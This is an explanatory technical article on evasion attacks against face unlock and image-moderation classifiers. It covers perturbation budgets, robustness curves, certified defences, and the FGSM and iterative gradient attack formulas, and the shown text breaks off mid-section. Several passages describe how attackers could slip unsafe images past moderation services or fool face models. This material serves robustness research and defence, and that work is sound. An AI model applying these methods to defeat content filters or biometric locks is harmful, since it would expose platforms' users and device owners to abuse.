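# Evasion attacks on face unlock and image moderation, and how their success depends on perturbation size

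## How face unlock and image moderation models decide, and what evasion means

Face unlock opens a phone when its camera sees the owner's face. Image moderation screens the pictures people upload to a website or app for sexual content, violence and other material the operator forbids. In both, a machine-learning model turns an image into a number, and the system compares that number with a cut-off called the decision threshold. An evasion attack is an attempt to make such a system decide wrongly by controlling its input image. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Evasion targets the finished system without changing the model.

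Some evasion attacks change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, while others are as crude as holding up a photograph. The success of the subtle attacks depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make. Researchers plot this relation as a robustness curve, which shows the share of inputs that a model still gets right at each size of change. But the model is only one stage of a phone's face unlock or a platform's moderation system, and an attack has to get through the other stages too.

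### A face unlock attempt

A face unlock attempt begins with capturing the face, the step where phones differ most. Apple's Face ID uses a dedicated sensor unit, the TrueDepth camera. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the unit looks for a face when the user wakes the phone, checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device, and then projects thousands of infrared dots. It reads the dots to form a depth map and also takes a flat infrared image. Most Android phones use only the ordinary front camera. Apple has now done the same on its first foldable phone. Simons (2026), in *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo*, reported in November that a test version of iOS adds camera-based unlocking to that model. The feature unlocks the phone but does not approve purchases.

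The quality of the captured image limits every later step in face unlock. Face unlock on Google's recent Pixel phones holds Android's highest biometric rating, yet Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google could soon solve Pixel's biggest face unlock flaw*, call it practically useless in low light. Face ID works in total darkness because it uses its own infrared light.

Next, a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face model from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors. Before the picture reaches the model, alignment also rotates and scales any pattern an attacker has added to the face, so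 a pattern that works only in one exact position may fail.

Liveness detection judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. Different systems run it at different stages. Apple trained an additional neural network to resist photos and masks, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. Android's compatibility rules for phone makers strongly recommend liveness detection but don't require it, though they limit how often a spoof may succeed.

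The face model converts the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. The model is trained to place images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart. The phone measures how close the new embedding is to those it stored when the owner enrolled, and it unlocks if the resulting similarity score reaches the decision threshold.

Face ID can update its enrolled data after setup. When it narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user enters the passcode straight afterwards, it captures the face again and adds the new representation to the enrolled ones for a limited number of matches. This lets it adapt to changes such as a new beard. A thief without the passcode can't trigger the update.

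Each failure counts towards lockout. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the limit at five unsuccessful matches, after which the phone requires the passcode. Android allows at most twenty, but in its two weaker biometric classes, the user must enter a PIN or similar credential, or use a stronger biometric, after three failed attempts. Lockout involves no machine learning, but it hampers evasion a great deal because many attacks rely on trial and error.

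### An uploaded image

A moderation system receives a file instead of a live scene. It decodes the file and usually resizes the picture to dimensions its model accepts, so a photo several thousand pixels wide may shrink to a few hundred. Shrinking it removes fine detail, including some that an attacker may have added.

The model then produces scores. For example, OpenAI's free moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harmful content, plus one flag for the image as a whole. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores more than 0.8 for violence. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated the scores to reflect how likely the content is to match the category.

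Only six of the thirteen categories work on images: sexual content, two for violence and three for self-harm. In the others, including hate and harassment, a picture without accompanying text scores zero regardless of what it shows. An uploader can therefore get an unaltered hateful drawing past a developer who relies on the hate score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives performance figures only for text, so developers cannot use it to judge how well the model handles images, even unaltered ones.

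The operator decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. An operator might remove images above one threshold, send a middle band to human reviewers and publish the rest. Operators partly have to guess where to set these thresholds. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a short skirt, and another user points out that the service does not return the threshold behind its own flag. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model, so operators may need to retune their thresholds.

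Human review offers limited protection against evasion. If a faint perturbation pushes a violent image's score below the review band, no reviewer sees the image, although a reviewer would recognise the violence at once.

Platforms use a separate method, hash matching, to detect images that people have already identified as forbidden. The operator computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the picture, and looks it up in a list of those images' hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single bit of the file changes. A perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture, and systems that use perceptual hashes accept near matches, so they need a threshold for how much two hashes may differ. Hash matching cannot recognise a new image, so platforms also need classifiers.

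### Decision thresholds and error rates

Even without an attacker, a face unlock system makes two kinds of mistakes. A false acceptance lets in a random other person, and a false rejection keeps the owner out. Moderation systems likewise pass some unsafe images and flag some harmless ones.

Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other. Take an invented test with 1,000 attempts by owners and 1,000,000 by strangers, where a higher score means a closer match:

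| Decision threshold | Owners rejected | False rejection rate | Strangers accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 3% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 80 | 8% | 10 | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 keeps out 99% of the strangers who got in before, but it also rejects owners eight times as often. Android requires a false acceptance rate below 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, and strongly recommends a false rejection rate under 10%. Of the thresholds in the table, only 0.70 meets the requirement.

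Apple states that a random person has less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13. *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (alexolma, 2026) quotes a Gizmodo report in which Apple describes the iPhone Duo's camera-based unlock as about as accurate as its fingerprint reader, at 1 in 50,000, and without the same protections.

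All these figures concern people who are not trying to fool the system. Google (2018) pointed out that neither error rate accounts for an active attacker, so the two are of little use for judging resilience to attacks. A phone could reject 999,999 out of a million strangers and still unlock for every printed photo of its owner. Android therefore defines a further measure, the spoof acceptance rate, as the chance that a system accepts a previously recorded, known good sample.

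The decision threshold also determines how far attackers have to move a score. In face unlock, a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but avoiding recognition easier. Suppose a stranger's face scores 0.30 against the owner's. To impersonate the owner, the stranger has to gain 0.20 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.40 at a threshold of 0.70. Someone who wants to avoid recognition, and whose own face normally scores 0.85, has to lose more than 0.35 at the lower threshold but just over 0.15 at the higher one. In image moderation, an operator who flags violence at 0.4 instead of 0.8 forces attackers to push the score further down, but also sends more harmless pictures to the review queue.

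### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call "obfuscation", means avoiding recognition, while impersonation means being accepted as a chosen other person. Impersonation is generally harder because the attacker's embedding has to land near that person's, whereas a dodger's only has to be far enough from their own enrolled embedding. Getting an unsafe image passed as safe resembles dodging, because the attacker only has to lower the "unsafe" score, whatever else the model takes the image for.

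The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can tell whether a small change helped, even when the decision stays the same. If the system returns only decisions, most small changes have no visible effect, and the search takes far more attempts. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on another model and hopes it also works on the target.

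Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva (2023), in *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, sort threats into five groups by the part of the system attacked: the sample presented, the stored template, the model, the hardware, and the transmission or storage of data. Three points of entry matter most for evasion: the attacker may submit a digital file, put an object in front of the camera, or inject a false feed behind the camera so that the software receives images the sensor never took. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a later survey of phones, adds a class of attacks that exploit the conditions in which an image is captured.

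Evasion is hard for a thief with a locked phone, who must impersonate one particular person, sees only whether the phone opens, and gets only a few tries. Even apps on an iPhone learn only whether Face ID authentication succeeded. Injecting image data is also difficult. Apple's sensor unit digitally signs its captures, randomises their sequence and projects a pattern specific to the device. Android requires its two stronger classes of face unlock to prevent anyone from injecting data to pass as the user, even if the operating system is compromised. Phones with a single ordinary camera may let other software read the frames, for instance to show a preview, but not alter them. The lowest class has no such requirement.

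That leaves the attacker with objects to put in front of the camera, such as a photo, a screen, a mask, or perhaps a printed pattern computed beforehand on another face model. The pattern would have to remain effective after printing, under room lighting and after alignment, and also pass liveness detection, all within those few tries. Dodging recognition has little point here, since an owner who does not want to unlock a phone can look away. It matters more for surveillance cameras, and for officials who check whether an applicant already holds a licence under another name.

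An uploader trying to evade moderation has a much easier task than someone attacking face unlock, because they control every pixel of the file and the system has to judge whatever arrives. They usually learn only whether the image appears. But if the platform relies on a public moderation service, an attacker may be able to open an account there and read the scores. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are realistic, because designers seldom publish their parameters. That objection is fair for phones but weaker for moderation, since some moderation models are free to download. Rate limits and account bans restrict the number of attempts, though far less tightly than a lockout after five failures.

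### How to measure the size of a change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model decide wrongly. To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change that the attacker may make. If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker looks for a δ such that the system decides wrongly on x + δ while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the change into a single number. Two norms are common:

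- the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the root of the summed squared changes.

A typical colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why a perturbation budget may be written as ε = 8/255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this budget lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 250 could end up with red between 112 and 128, green between 56 and 72, and blue between 242 and the maximum of 255.

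Perturbation sizes measured under different norms are not directly comparable. A face image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If pixel values are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1 and every value changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √37,632 × 8/255, or about 6.1. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same barely visible change has an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is also 1, almost 32 times as large as 8/255. A reported ε therefore means little without the norm, the scale of the pixel values and, for ℓ2, the size of the image. Neither norm is much use for a sticker or a pair of printed glasses, because the attacker can change a small area as strongly as they like, so the natural limit is the size of that area.

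A perturbation's effect on the score also depends on its direction, not just its size. To optimise a perturbation, the attacker searches for many tiny changes that all push the score the same way, using the model's gradients in white-box attacks. With random noise of the same size, the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out.

Blur, compression and cropping are ordinary transformations that need not be designed to fool a model, but they can be very large by the measures above. Where a black area meets a white one, blur may turn the pixels on both sides mid-grey, a change of about 127 steps, or roughly sixteen times the 8/255 budget. A model may handle that blur and still fail on an optimised change of 8 steps, or it may withstand the optimised change and fail on the blur. An attacker may try blur first because it takes almost no effort. A developer who tests only one kind of change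 therefore learns little about how the model handles the other.

An attack with a printed photo of the owner involves no perturbation. Maple and colleagues call it the simplest attack, since it takes one picture of the victim and a high-quality printer. The face model correctly matches the photo to the owner, and a model that withstood every perturbation up to 8/255 would do the same. Only the sensor and liveness detection can stop this attack. Face ID matches against depth, which a flat print lacks. A phone with one ordinary camera has to look for signs of life such as movement, but a video of the owner played on a tablet can show blinking and changes of expression.

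## Robustness as a function of perturbation size

For any image that a model gets right, there is a smallest change that makes the model go wrong. This change is the image's minimum perturbation, and its size is

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the system decides wrongly on x + δ,

where x + δ must still be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. An image that the model already gets wrong has r(x) = 0. An attacker with a budget of ε can succeed on an image only if r(x) ≤ ε.

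For N test images, the robustness curve is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with r(x) > ε) / N.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five unmodified test images, and the other four have minimum perturbations of 1/255, 3/255, 3/255 and 9/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. The curve starts at 80%, the model's ordinary accuracy, and drops to 60% at 1/255, 20% at 3/255 and zero at 9/255. Its height at each budget is the robust accuracy at that budget. The curve can never rise, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

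A face system has separate robustness curves for dodging and impersonation. Raising the decision threshold makes the system more robust to impersonation but less robust to dodging at a given perturbation size.

### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that a 112 by 112 face image, which has 37,632 values, scores 0.3 above the decision threshold, and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001.

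To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001 × ε, but together they lower it by 37,632 × 0.001 × ε, or about 37.6ε. The total reaches 0.3 when ε is about 0.008, or 2.03/255, provided no pixel is already at the end of its range. Image files store values in whole steps of 1/255, so the attacker would move about 1,240 values by three steps and the rest by two.

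If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the contributions typically add up to only 0.001 × ε × √37,632, or 0.194ε, in either direction. At the same ε, the score moves by about 0.0015, 194 times less than under the attack. Random noise of 25/255, about twelve times as strong as the attacker's change, would still leave the threshold more than fifteen standard deviations away. A developer who tested this model only with random noise would think it very robust. Deep networks show the same gap. Adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

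The example applies only partly to deep networks. For a small enough change, most deep networks behave almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the score at that image. That is why an attacker who can compute the gradient does much better than chance. But the gradient changes as the image does, so an estimate made at the original image can be very inaccurate after a few steps, and the attacker has to recompute it many times.

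The example also does not explain why training produces networks with such steep gradients relative to their margins. Brau and colleagues describe an early partial answer from Szegedy and colleagues, who treated a network as a chain of operations and calculated upper limits on how much these could amplify a change. The limits were very large, so they do not rule out strong amplification, but they do not prove that it happens either.

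For a linear model, the minimum perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and under ℓ2 it is the margin divided by the square root of the summed squared weights. In the example these come to 0.008 and 1.55. Their ratio is the same for every image, so the two robustness curves have the same shape. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves this for linear classifiers in general and points out that the shapes can differ for non-linear ones. A deep network's ℓ∞ curve is therefore no substitute for its ℓ2 curve.

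### Why one budget misleads

Risse and colleagues use a toy example to show that when robustness is reported at a single perturbation budget, the choice of budget can determine which of two classifiers looks much more robust. Both classifiers separate a set of points perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that runs within ε of half the points and stays more than 2ε away from the rest. The other has a squiggly boundary that lies between ε and 2ε from every point. With a budget of ε, an attacker can make the smooth classifier misclassify half the points and the squiggly one none. With a budget of 2ε, the attacker can still make the smooth classifier misclassify only half the points, but can make the squiggly one misclassify all of them.

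The same thing happens with real models. Risse and colleagues attacked small networks trained in five different ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One defence was adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels. Another, robust-loss training, minimises a provable upper limit on the model's worst-case loss. Two more push the decision boundary away from the training images, one of them in combination with adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞, converted from the published error rates:

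| Budget | No defence | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide margin plus adversarial training | Wide margins for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best defence at 1/255, the third best at 4/255 and the worst at 8/255. All three perturbation sizes are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a paper could report any one of them without the choice seeming unusual. The figures come from one attack method, and a stronger attack might lower some of them more than others, but the 19-point gap between adversarial training and robust-loss training at 8/255 is large.

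Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness, from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, gave results for only one perturbation budget. Five examined a wide range, but three of those analyzed randomized smoothing, a method that already yields a separate radius for each image. The customary budgets also had no stated rationale. Risse and colleagues argue that researchers should choose budgets based on the data set, because the same number can be a small change for one kind of data and a large one for another.

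A fixed budget can also distort training. If a developer trains a model to withstand changes up to 0.1, the training may move the boundary just past 0.1 and no further, which a test at 0.1 alone would not reveal. Risse and colleagues examined two models, among others, that were trained on images of handwritten digits and of clothing and whose robustness curves bend at about the budget used in training. They treat this as a possible sign of overfitting.

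### Minimum-norm attacks and frontiers

Many evaluations still use a single perturbation budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that this approach gives only one point on the curve of robustness against perturbation size and doesn't show how close the attacks came to the worst case. A good score may therefore reflect a strong defence or weak attacks.

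Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that flips the decision, whereas AutoAttack searches within a fixed budget and reports whether it succeeded. Scionis and colleagues add a new minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, which first estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the model's gradient, much as in the linear example. It then takes gradient steps within that distance, shrinking the permitted distance towards the smallest successful change so far after a success and expanding it after a failure. One run gives a distance for every image, and together these distances give the whole curve.

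No single attack is best on every image. Suppose attack A needs a change of 3/255 to flip the classification of one image and 7/255 to flip that of another, while attack B needs 5/255 and 4/255. Keeping the smaller change for each image gives 3/255 and 4/255, which produces a lower robustness curve than either attack alone. Scionis and colleagues do this for a pool of attacks and call the result the attack frontier. They then score each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier.

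Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so they select from it. They measure computation in queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that most reduces the gap between the combined curve and the frontier per added query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The team built these ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model from either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

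With 12,000 queries, the ensembles came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. For one ImageNet model at the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average, so the main benefit of the new method for that norm is that it gives the complete curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

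To rank models, the team turns the construction around. For each image they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, and the resulting curve is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares each model with it:

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

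A model that matched the frontier at every budget would score 100%. The index can reverse a ranking based on a single budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a model by Gowal and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 66.7%, slightly below two other models at 67.8% and 67.9%. On the index, it leads with 87.7%, while the other two score about 84%, so its robust accuracy must be higher than theirs at other budgets.

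Rankings also change with the norm. The Gowal model, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranks sixteenth of twenty under ℓ2. A model trained for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, ranks first under ℓ1 and third under ℓ2 but sixteenth under ℓ∞. A developer who expects several kinds of digital change therefore needs a robustness curve for each.

Scionis and colleagues also reran AutoAttack at a range of perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the rankings, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking follows ordinary accuracy when the budget is close to zero. But some pairs of models also swap places above the usual budget, so the higher-ranked model may be the weaker one against an attacker with a somewhat larger budget.

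The index has weaknesses. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero, which may include changes that no attacker would bother to hide. Its scores depend on which models are in the pool. All the attacks use gradients, so the index can overrate a defence that merely makes gradients useless. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the last two weaknesses and advise developers to look at the part of the curve that matters for their use.

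More queries can only lower a measured robustness curve, so a developer can sometimes reject a new model early. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, the developer can skip the remaining 8,000 queries. This comparison holds only for the attacks in the ensemble, because a future attack might lower the established model's curve more.

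### What attacks and proofs establish

A successful attack gives an upper limit on robustness. If it changes the model's output on an image with a perturbation of size 1.8, the smallest perturbation that works is at most 1.8, but a better attack might need only 0.6. A measured robustness curve, which averages over many images, can therefore overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it.

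A proof gives a lower limit. A certificate is a radius c(x) within which no change can flip the decision, whatever method the attacker uses. If the attack finds a distance d(x), then

c(x) ≤ r(x) ≤ d(x).

If an image has a certificate of 0.5 and an attack succeeds at a distance of 1.8, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision lies between those values. A small certificate may reflect a loose proof rather than a weak model. Because a wrong decision can also have a large certificate, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) similarly divides existing evaluations of face recognition into attacks and formal analysis.

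Calculating r(x) exactly is rarely possible. For common types of network, deciding whether any change within a given budget flips the decision is NP-complete, and exact methods become too slow as networks grow. Most certificates therefore give a radius smaller than r(x) within which the decision is guaranteed not to change.

One approach limits how fast the score can change. If every perturbation δ changes the score by at most L × ‖δ‖, the model has a Lipschitz constant of L, and no perturbation smaller than m/L can flip a decision with margin m. In the linear example, L is 0.194 under the ℓ2 norm, so the certified radius is 0.3/0.194, or 1.55, which equals the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the decision.

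For deep networks, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one that is much larger than necessary. If each of twenty layers amplifies a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the product is about 3,325, and even a margin of 10 would yield a radius of only 0.003. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of at most 1 and train them to produce wide margins. Computing the certificate then takes a single pass through the network.

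### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate for any classifier, however complicated. It adds random noise to the image, runs the classifier on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the classifier returns the winning class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let p be greater than one half. The certified radius follows from how far an attacker's change δ could reduce p in the worst case:

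1. The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on x. The attacker's change moves the centre to x + δ. The points that the classifier assigns to A make up a region that contains a share p of the original cloud.
2. In the worst case, this region contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible. It then consists of the points that the shift makes least likely compared with before. For normal noise, that comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat plane at right angles to δ. This step is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.
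3. Let t be the distance from x to the plane. The near side contains a share Φ(t/σ) of the original cloud, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since this share is p, t = σΦ⁻¹(p).
4. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the plane by ‖δ‖, which leaves a share Φ((t − ‖δ‖)/σ) on the near side. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, and so as long as ‖δ‖ < t.

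The certified radius under the ℓ2 norm is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. It uses 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 fresh ones to estimate p, and it allows a 0.1% chance that the estimated limit is too high. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 copies come out as "cat". The lower limit on p is about 0.9865, Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. If the lower limit fell below one half, the classifier would abstain.

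Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of radius 0.55 moves each value by about 2.5/255. On a 112 by 112 face image, it would move each value by only 0.7/255, less than one step in pixel value. Even if the model classified all 10,000 copies as "cat", the radius would be only 0.80. A larger radius requires more samples or stronger noise, and strong noise makes the images harder to classify.

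The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the operator has to classify many noisy copies of every image in normal use. This would be a lot of computation for a phone that has to unlock almost instantly.

### What current methods can certify

Much recent work has reduced the computation that certificates require. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a version of smoothing that is nearly ten times as fast as the conventional one. In its comparison with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, the best of them certified 69.8% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, but only 43.7% at 2.0 and 29.2% at 3.0. An ℓ1 change of 3.0 is just enough to turn one black pixel white. Without noise in training, the same method certified about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

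Under ℓ2, researchers usually report radii of up to about 1. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) improves on earlier certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models still do better, but they take 9 to 12 times as long.

Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant were long held back by their small size, mostly no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to between one and two billion parameters, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. Accuracy kept improving with size. The design leaves out attention, the central component of transformer models, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer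 certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image model. A developer whose moderation model is a transformer can still use smoothing, but this requires many passes per image.

### Certificates for face recognition

Certificates for classifiers do not carry over directly to faces. A classifier scores a fixed list of classes, and its certificate depends on the gap between the two highest scores. A face system has to compare people who were not in its training data, using the angle between two embeddings. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, gave the first certificate for this setting. They prove that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is sufficient here too, and that the certified radius is proportional to the embedding's length before the system scales it to a standard length.

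In such a model, a change of size ‖δ‖ in the image moves the tip of the embedding by at most ‖δ‖, which turns a long embedding by only a small angle. With a length of 2 and a gap of 20 degrees to the decision threshold, the attacker needs a change of at least 2 × sin 20°, or about 0.68. Doubling the length doubles this radius, although Paik and colleagues also found an upper limit on how large it can get. When they applied an existing training method to typical face models, the radii were very small, so they developed another method that makes them larger.

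Kim, Paik and colleagues later attacked this certified model in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025). They set the decision threshold so that the model accepted 0.1% of random strangers. An attack that changed the pixels of one face to match another succeeded in 25.5% of cases, with an average ℓ2 change of 6.71. On a 112 by 112 image with values from 0 to 1, that would amount to about 9/255 per value. The certificate covers only changes within its radius, so this result does not contradict it. Kim and colleagues note that the changes were well beyond the usual limits for adversarial examples.

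Kim and colleagues had far more success with a different attack, which generates synthetic faces that look unlike the target but have a similar embedding. Depending on the sex or race chosen for the synthetic face, 76% to 91% of them matched the target and showed the chosen attribute. The certificate covers only small changes δ to an existing picture, so it does not apply to this attack, which generates a new face.

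Four adversarially trained face models accepted none of these synthetic faces and fewer than 4% of the pixel attacks. But at the same false acceptance rate, they recognised only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs, compared with 84% for the certified model. Even the best of the four would be impractical for face unlock, because it would reject the phone's owner about half the time.

Smoothing has given weak guarantees for faces as well. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied it to changes in a face's appearance that should preserve identity. Certified accuracy was "remarkably low", even though the models had withstood the attacks tested. The paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool the models. That may well be true, but low certified accuracy does not prove it, because the certified perturbation size may be far below the smallest one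 that fools the model.

### Certified radii and physical attacks

Changes made with physical objects are far larger than any of these radii. Suppose a face model had a certified ℓ2 radius of 1, at the upper end of what researchers report for image classifiers. An attacker would reach that radius by changing four values, little more than one pixel, by 0.5 each, which is half the full range. Printed glasses that cover 5% of a 112 by 112 face image affect about 1,880 values. If they change each by 0.5 on average, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 22.

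Ordinary changes in conditions can exceed the radius just as easily. Brightening every value by 0.1, as a lamp might, gives an ℓ2 change of 19. The model may still handle this change, but the certificate does not guarantee it. A certificate against glasses or stickers would instead need to limit the area changed, and one against lighting would need to limit how the light varies.

The mismatch is smaller for image moderation, where an uploader can make digital changes of the size that a certificate covers. But the uploader can also exceed an ℓ2 radius of 1 as long as people can still make out the picture, so some audits of moderation services set the perturbation budget by image similarity instead.

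## Laboratory attacks on face verification with full access to the model

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. In laboratory tests, researchers give the attacker full access to the face model, which a phone thief does not have, to find out how small a change can fool the model.

Most of these tests cover only the face model. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) notes that such attacks become less practical against complete systems, because anti-spoofing models catch many of the altered images. Physical attacks also have to work after the perturbation is printed and captured by a camera.

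### Objectives for dodging and impersonation

Researchers designed the best-known gradient attacks for classifiers, whose class scores a face verification model lacks. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, therefore aimed the attacks at the squared distance between two embeddings:

D(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, scaled to length 1. D ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones, and is 2 for embeddings at right angles. The system accepts a pair if D is below the decision threshold τ. Because D measures distance, a lower threshold is stricter.

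Let x be the attacker's own picture and y the enrolled one. Within a perturbation budget ε, the attacker looks for a change δ that does one of the following:

- for dodging, where y shows the attacker, it makes D(x + δ, y) as large as possible, and the attack succeeds once D reaches τ;
- for impersonation, where y shows the victim, it makes D(x + δ, y) as small as possible, and the attack succeeds once D falls below τ.

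Yang and colleagues used the same picture y to compute each attack and to evaluate it, so their attacker effectively has the enrolled image. A real impersonator would usually have a different photo of the victim, with a slightly different embedding.

The laboratory attacks also changed each picture after it was cropped and aligned, so the perturbation reached the model intact. An attacker who alters a whole photograph has to allow for the crop, which removes any change outside it. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), the aligned crop covered 60.7% of the photograph on average. A standard gradient attack put 62.3% of its squared change inside that area, hardly more than an even spread would. An attack that concentrated on the face put 97.2% there.

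### FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. For dodging, it computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, y)),

where ∇D is the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels. Every value moves by the full budget in the direction that increases D, and for impersonation the plus becomes a minus. This would be the best possible attack on a linear model, but a deep network's gradient changes along the way.

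The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇D(xₖ, y))).

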